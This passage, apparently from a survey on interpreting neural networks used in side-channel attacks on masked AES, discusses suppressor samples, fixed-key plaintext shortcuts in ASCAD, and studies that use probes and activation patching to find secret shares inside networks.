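A mark on a suppressor is mostly unhelpful to a hardware designer, since no instruction there handles the secret and there is nothing to rewrite. It still has some value, because an attacker who could not use the suppressor would need more traces. For someone judging the attribution method, the same mark is correct if the network uses the sample, but an SNR reference cannot show whether it does. *cc-Shapley* argues that measuring importance requires causal knowledge as well as data. Side-channel researchers have more of this knowledge than most researchers, since they can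 read the program and know the order in which the chip performs its steps.

In the simulations, filtering creates suppressors, and recorded traces are filtered too. But no published study seems to have measured how much suppressors contribute to the disagreement between attribution maps and SNR on recorded traces such as those in ASCAD.

### When the plaintext predicts the label

A network can also use samples that are related to the label only because of how the experimenter collected the traces. Wilming and colleagues mention watermarks in photographs, which can predict the class in one image collection but be absent from another. In side-channel data, the equivalent is a key that never changes.

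Each plaintext byte p then goes with exactly one label z, so a sample that reveals p is enough to predict the label. But the plaintext is not secret, and its leakage reveals nothing about the key.

Suppose a network learns only to read p, from traces recorded with a key byte of 17. It then predicts S(p ⊕ 17) for each trace, and 17 ranks first when the log probabilities are summed for each key candidate. If the test traces also use 17, the key rank is 0 and the attack seems to have worked. But 17 still ranks first if the test traces use 200. This failure cannot show up in ASCAD's fixed-key set. In the variable-key set, the random training keys make the plaintext byte independent of the label, which removes the shortcut.

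Egger, Schamberger and colleagues (2022), in *A Second Look at the ASCAD Databases*, asked whether using a fixed key influences training. The fixed-key and variable-key ASCAD traces also differ in sampling rate and length, so comparing them directly would not isolate the effect of the key. For the larger of their two convolutional networks, they therefore plotted results for a separate fixed-key condition alongside those for the original fixed-key set and for variable-key training. They concluded that "fixed key training overestimates attack results", and the smaller network's results also supported this. They did not identify the cause, and the networks' use of the plaintext is only one possibility.

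In *Weakly Profiling Side-channel Analysis*, Wu, Perin and Picek label fixed-key traces with plaintext bytes instead of S-box outputs, using the one-to-one relation between the two. They point out that the two kinds of label are equivalent for training, but warn that plaintext leakage can divert the network from key-dependent values, and advise removing it first. Because the labels are equivalent, the warning also applies to a network trained on S-box outputs under a fixed key.

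There is some evidence that the usual ASCAD window contains little direct leakage of the plaintext. With a fixed key, sorting the traces by z or by p gives the same 256 groups, and therefore the same SNR curve. Benadjila and colleagues found no first-order leakage of z for the third byte, so they would have found none of p either. Wu and colleagues measured correlations with the plaintext below 0.04 in all their datasets, including two from ASCAD. A linear leak of that size would have an SNR of at most 0.0016, which is below the SNR expected by chance from 50,000 traces.

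However, these checks test each sample separately. If the chip also masks the plaintext, a network could learn to combine the plaintext's shares, a possibility Wu and colleagues also raise, and neither curve would show it. A template attack that used the same fixed key for training and testing would not expose this shortcut either, because its model could learn the same relation. This slightly weakens Masure and colleagues' evidence that the unexplained peaks in their gradient map marked real leakage of the secret.

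Yap and colleagues' search is more reassuring, at least for their own network. The five samples it kept from the fixed-key traces all lie where the masks and masked S-box outputs leak, so the network could find the key without a separate plaintext cue.

If a network did rely on the plaintext, a correct attribution map would mark the samples where the chip handles it. An SNR reference built from the masks and masked S-box values could be flat there, in which case those marks would count as errors. Under the rule that importance requires dependence on the target, unmasked plaintext leakage would count as important in fixed-key traces but not in variable-key ones, although the chip does the same thing in both. No published experiment seems to have shown a side-channel network relying on the plaintext in this way.

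## Finding the secret shares inside the network

An attribution map scores the samples that enter a network. The network's activations, the intermediate numbers its layers compute between those samples and the prediction, are more direct evidence of what it computes. A network that predicts the S-box output of a masked chip has to combine the shares, so its activations should depend on both shares at some stage.

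### How much each layer retains about a share

Perin, Wu and Picek (2022), in *I Know What Your Layers Did*, measured how much information about the shares survives in each layer. Their measure, perceived information, depends on a model q that predicts a value y from a layer's activations a. Over N traces it is

PI = H(Y) + (1/N) · Σ_i log2 q(y_i | a_i)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the value before anyone looks at the trace, which is 8 bits for a random byte. If q gives every value the same probability, 1/256, each logarithm is −8 and the perceived information is zero. If q gives the correct value a probability of 1/64 on every trace, the result is 8 − 6 = 2 bits. A model that is confidently wrong gets a negative result. Perceived information is a lower bound on the true mutual information, so a low value may mean that the layer holds little about the share or that q is a poor model.

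Calculating this requires knowing the share's value in every trace, so the method works only if the masks were recorded. The experimenter can then follow a share through the network. Suppose the first layer's activations carry information about both the mask and the masked output, while the last layer's carry information about the S-box output and almost none about the mask. The network must then have combined the shares somewhere in between and discarded the mask, which was no longer needed.

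Perin and colleagues interpret their measurements with information bottleneck theory, which holds that a network first fits its training data and then compresses away whatever does not help predict the label. On masked AES traces, they report where networks learn relevant features and compress irrelevant ones, including noise.

A layer can contain information that the network doesn't use. Even a layer with random weights would pass on much of what the samples reveal about the mask, and later layers could leave it unused. An intervention can test whether the network uses this information. According to Karayalçin and colleagues, Perin's team carried one out by using the known masks to fix one share at zero inside the network, then checking that the output followed the other share.

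### Looking where training suddenly improves

Karayalçin, Krček and Picek wanted to do the same without the masks, which an evaluator often lacks. They released their study in February 2025 as *It's Not Just a Phase*, and the NeurIPS machine learning conference accepted it later that year as *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*. They assume the network has already recovered the key byte. The experimenter can therefore calculate the correct S-box output for every test trace, but doesn't know either share.

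Earlier work on masked chips described an "initial plateau", a period in which the loss on test traces does not improve, followed by a sudden improvement. A plateau is plausible with masking, because a network that has found one share still cannot predict anything. Karayalçin and colleagues call the sudden improvements phase transitions, and examine the network just after each one to see what it has learned.

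To find the transitions, they plot the perceived information of the network's predictions after each epoch (one pass through the training data). They do this for three sets of traces, using networks with only fully connected layers.

| Traces | Chip | Training traces | Network | Epochs with a sudden improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHES_CTF, power | 32-bit ARM Cortex-M4 | 30,000 | 4 layers of 40 neurons | 15 to 40, and 70 to 85 |
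| ESHARD, electromagnetic | 32-bit ARM Cortex-M4 | 90,000 | 4 layers of 40 neurons | around 4 |
| ASCAD variable key, electromagnetic | 8-bit AVR | 200,000 | 6 layers of 100 neurons | 8 to 12, then a slight gain until 25 |

Next they look at the logits, the class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. Single traces are too noisy to interpret, so they group the test traces by correct class and average the logits in each group. The averages show which classes the network can distinguish and which it confuses.

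In the third step, Karayalçin and colleagues examine the activations. A layer of 40 neurons produces 40 numbers per trace, too many to plot, so they compute principal components, the directions in which these numbers vary most from trace to trace. They plot each trace as a point using two components and colour the points by the distinctions they found in the logits. The useful structure generally appeared within the first four components, though finding the right ones took some manual work.

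### The grid on CHES_CTF

For CHES_CTF, the network predicts only the Hamming weight of the S-box output (the number of ones in it), so there are nine classes, from 0 to 8. After the first transition, the logits separated high weights from low ones. In a plot of two components from the first layer, high-weight traces lay along one diagonal and low-weight traces along the other.

A network that had learned roughly how many ones each share contains would produce this pattern, with each component corresponding to one share. If both shares have few ones, or both have many, most of their bits agree and their exclusive-or has few ones. If one share has few and the other has many, most bits differ and the exclusive-or has many ones. The standard second-order statistic, the product of the two centred measurements, relies on the same relation.

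After the second transition the network also separated even weights from odd ones. The same plot now showed a grid in which even and odd points alternated, with about nine steps in each direction, one for each possible weight of a share. The explanation is a short formula. For two bytes a and b,

HW(a ⊕ b) = HW(a) + HW(b) − 2 · HW(a AND b)

where HW counts the ones and AND keeps those that both bytes have in the same position. The last term is always even, so the weight of the secret is even exactly when the weights of the two shares add up to an even number.

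| Ones in the mask | Ones in the masked output | Possible numbers of ones in the S-box output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 6, 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |

Miscounting the ones in either share by one turns even into odd, but a rough count is enough to tell high from low. This probably explains why the even-odd distinction came later. The even-odd distinction doesn't give the network the full answer, either. When both shares have four ones, the S-box output has four ones in 51 per cent of cases and some other even number in the rest.

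### Fixing one share to read the other

A grid in a plot could be a by-product that later layers don't use. Karayalçin and colleagues test this with activation patching, which replaces part of the activations mid-run and then runs the remaining layers on the altered values.

If one component represents the number of ones in a share, setting it to its value for zero ones should make the network behave as if that share were 00000000. The exclusive-or of zero with any byte is that byte, so the network should then predict the number of ones in the other share. Setting the component to its value for eight ones should change the prediction to 8 minus that number, because exclusive-or with 11111111 flips every bit.

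The network mostly predicts Hamming weights between 3 and 5, because these are the most common, so its predictions can't be used directly. Karayalçin and colleagues instead subtract the logits of the low weights (0 to 3) from those of the high weights (5 to 8) and sort the traces by the difference. A random byte has no ones with probability 1/256 and a single one with probability 8/256, so out of 10,000 test traces they assign a weight of 0 to the lowest 39 or so, a weight of 1 to the next 312, and so on up to 8. Repeating the procedure with the other component fixed gives the other share.

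The sorting forces the recovered weights into the right distribution, so that distribution is no evidence that the method worked. To check the result, the experimenter groups the traces by the recovered weight of one share and calculates the SNR at every sample. On CHES_CTF, one recovered share produced SNR spikes early in the trace, which the researchers attribute to the chip loading and preparing the mask. The other produced spikes later, when the chip handles the masked S-box output. From the positions of the spikes, the experimenter learns which share is which and where each one leaks, without having seen a mask.

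This is weaker confirmation than an SNR curve of known masks, because the recovered weights come from the same traces. If a component only followed the electrical noise at one sample, sorting the traces by that component would produce a tall spike there even though nothing leaked. But such a component would not help predict the secret, and the CHES_CTF spikes appeared at times that fit the chip's operations. The researchers chose the component's fixed value, −20, by hand because it separated the groups most clearly.

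ESHARD offers a better check because Karayalçin and colleagues also plotted the components against the true share values. The network trained on it went through only one transition and learned to distinguish high weights from low ones, but not even weights from odd ones. The diagonals in the plot were tilted, so the researchers rotated the components before fixing one of them, then rotated them back. The distribution of the recovered weights closely matched that of the true weights.

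The same arrangement of high and low weights had appeared on CHES_CTF after the first transition. Karayalçin and colleagues take this as support for weak universality, the hypothesis that networks trained separately on similar tasks tend to learn similar features. The two cases have a lot in common, though, since both chips are Cortex-M4s that leak mainly through Hamming weight, and the researchers reused the ESHARD network design unchanged for CHES_CTF.

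### Two bits at a time on ASCAD

The ASCAD chip does not leak the whole Hamming weight evenly, and its network predicts all 256 values of the S-box output. Karayalçin and colleagues therefore added linear probes, small classifiers that predict a single bit from a layer's activations, with a chance accuracy of 50%.

During the sudden improvement between epochs 8 and 12, the probes became better at predicting the two lowest bits of the S-box input, p ⊕ k. They then became better at predicting the two lowest bits of the S-box output, until epoch 25. Probes for the other bits stayed at around 0.55.

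The network therefore learned the S-box input first, although its labels were S-box outputs. To use the two input bits, it must have learned part of the S-box. If the bits are 00, for example, it has to raise the scores of the 64 outputs whose inputs end in 00, which are scattered across the 256 classes. The original analysis of ASCAD omitted the masked input and its mask, but both occlusion studies found networks using this pair on the variable-key traces. The probes lead to the same conclusion without removing any samples.

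Karayalçin and colleagues also estimated how much of the network's behaviour these four bits explain. Two input bits and two output bits divide the 256 possible outputs into 16 groups. A probe on the last layer picked the right group for 64 per cent of traces, compared with about 6 per cent by chance. The researchers then spread each group's probability evenly over its members, so that the predictions used only the four bits. These predictions had a perceived information of 2.47 bits, compared with 2.58 for the network itself. The four bits therefore account for nearly all of the network's perceived information, and the remaining 0.11 bits must come from something else.

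The components showed a grid again, but with three rows and three columns instead of the four expected for two-bit values. This is because two of the four values of each share leak almost identically, which would happen if both bits contributed equally to the measurement, since 01 and 10 each contain a single 1. By epoch 25, a similar grid for the output bits had appeared in the third and fourth components.

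Patching was much less successful here. Fixing the components of the input shares in the second layer, where the grid was visible, did not work, so the researchers patched a similar structure they found in the first layer. The recovered values produced SNR peaks for the expected shares, but these were significantly lower than those for the true shares. For the output pair, one recovered share fell into two groups and the other into three, instead of four. Combining the two recovered input shares did not give the correct input bits. The researchers describe the result as a reasonable clustering that needs further processing to yield actual share values.

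In the second layer, fixing one component did not isolate one share, although a clear grid had suggested it would. This failure shows why the intervention is necessary.

### Other networks, other ways of looking inside

In a Leiden bachelor's thesis, *Mechanistic Interpretability in Deep Learning-Based Side-Channel Attacks*, Sips (2025) tried the method on different networks, a convolutional one and a small fully connected one with three layers of 20 neurons, both trained on the variable-key ASCAD traces. The internal structure was less clear than in the original study. Probes for the two lowest input bits reached only about 0.6 accuracy, and most others stayed near chance. One of the two output bits was so hard to predict that Sips left it out of the later plots.

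The components formed two or three clusters instead of four, and traces with input bits 00 and 11 tended to lie close together. Sips suggests that the networks may represent the parity of the two bits (whether they are the same or different) more than their exact values. This would make sense if the two bits leak about equally, because the total number of ones in the two shares then reveals the parity.

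Sips attributes the lower accuracy to less exploitable information in these traces. But the cause is uncertain, because the thesis and the earlier work by Karayalçin and colleagues used different networks and different windows. The thesis used the standard window of 1,400 samples, while Karayalçin and colleagues averaged a window of 20,000 samples down to 2,000. The thesis supports one specific finding, since the same two input bits stood out in both of its networks. It is not fully independent, as Karayalçin was one of its supervisors. It reports no patching results, but Sips recommends patching to find out which of the structures affect the predictions.

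The thesis also describes an older paper, *Kilroy Was Here* (Valk, Picek and Bhasin, 2021), which compared hidden layers across datasets using a statistical measure of similarity. Layers were more alike when the chips leaked in the same way than when they had the same countermeasures. This is consistent with CHES_CTF and ESHARD resembling each other while ASCAD shows a different pattern, even though all three are masked.

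Hajra and Mukhopadhyay (2025) did similar work on transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to relate distant parts of their input. In *Black Box to Blueprint*, they developed a way to visualise how leakage from the shares moves through the layers of their own transformer, EstraNet, and recombines into the secret. The visualisations revealed a weakness in the attention mechanism on long traces, so they added a setting that controls how the attention starts out before training. With traces of up to 250,000 samples, the improved network needed only three traces to rank the correct key first, whereas the original had failed with 5,000. The explanation passed a practical test by leading to a successful repair, as did the retrained networks of Wouters and colleagues in the dispute over network design, but the setting may have helped for other reasons.

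In *Neural Leakage Model*, Yap, Bhasin and Zhang (2025) train a network to learn how a device's measurements depend on the values it handles. They then convert the network into an exactly equivalent polynomial, which an evaluator can read without interpreting activations. The method works for networks designed for this conversion, but it does not explain the ordinary classifiers that most attribution studies examine.

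No study from 2026 seems to have repeated the patching experiments on further chips or networks.

### From a component back to the samples

Successful patching shows that a component affects the output in the predicted way, but it is weaker evidence that the network normally works through that component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that fixing a small set of directions in a network's activations can change the output as if a feature had changed, even though the effect comes from a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. The CHES_CTF experiment fixed a component near the edge of its range, which was meant to represent a share value that occurs in one trace out of 256. Most of the resulting combinations of activations therefore rarely or never occur with real traces, much like the altered inputs in an occlusion study. On ESHARD, the agreement with the true shares makes a misleading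 pathway less likely.

Even a correct explanation of a component does not identify the samples it relies on. Each component depends on the whole trace, and these experiments use the SNR of the recovered share to link components to individual samples. The SNR curve shows every place where the share leaks, including any that the network does not use.

The SNR curve for a recovered share can also be flat at a sample the network uses. If the network uses a sample as a suppressor variable, to cancel noise in the samples that leak the share, the component depends on that sample, but the share's SNR can be zero there. A gradient taken from the component back to the trace would mark the sample.
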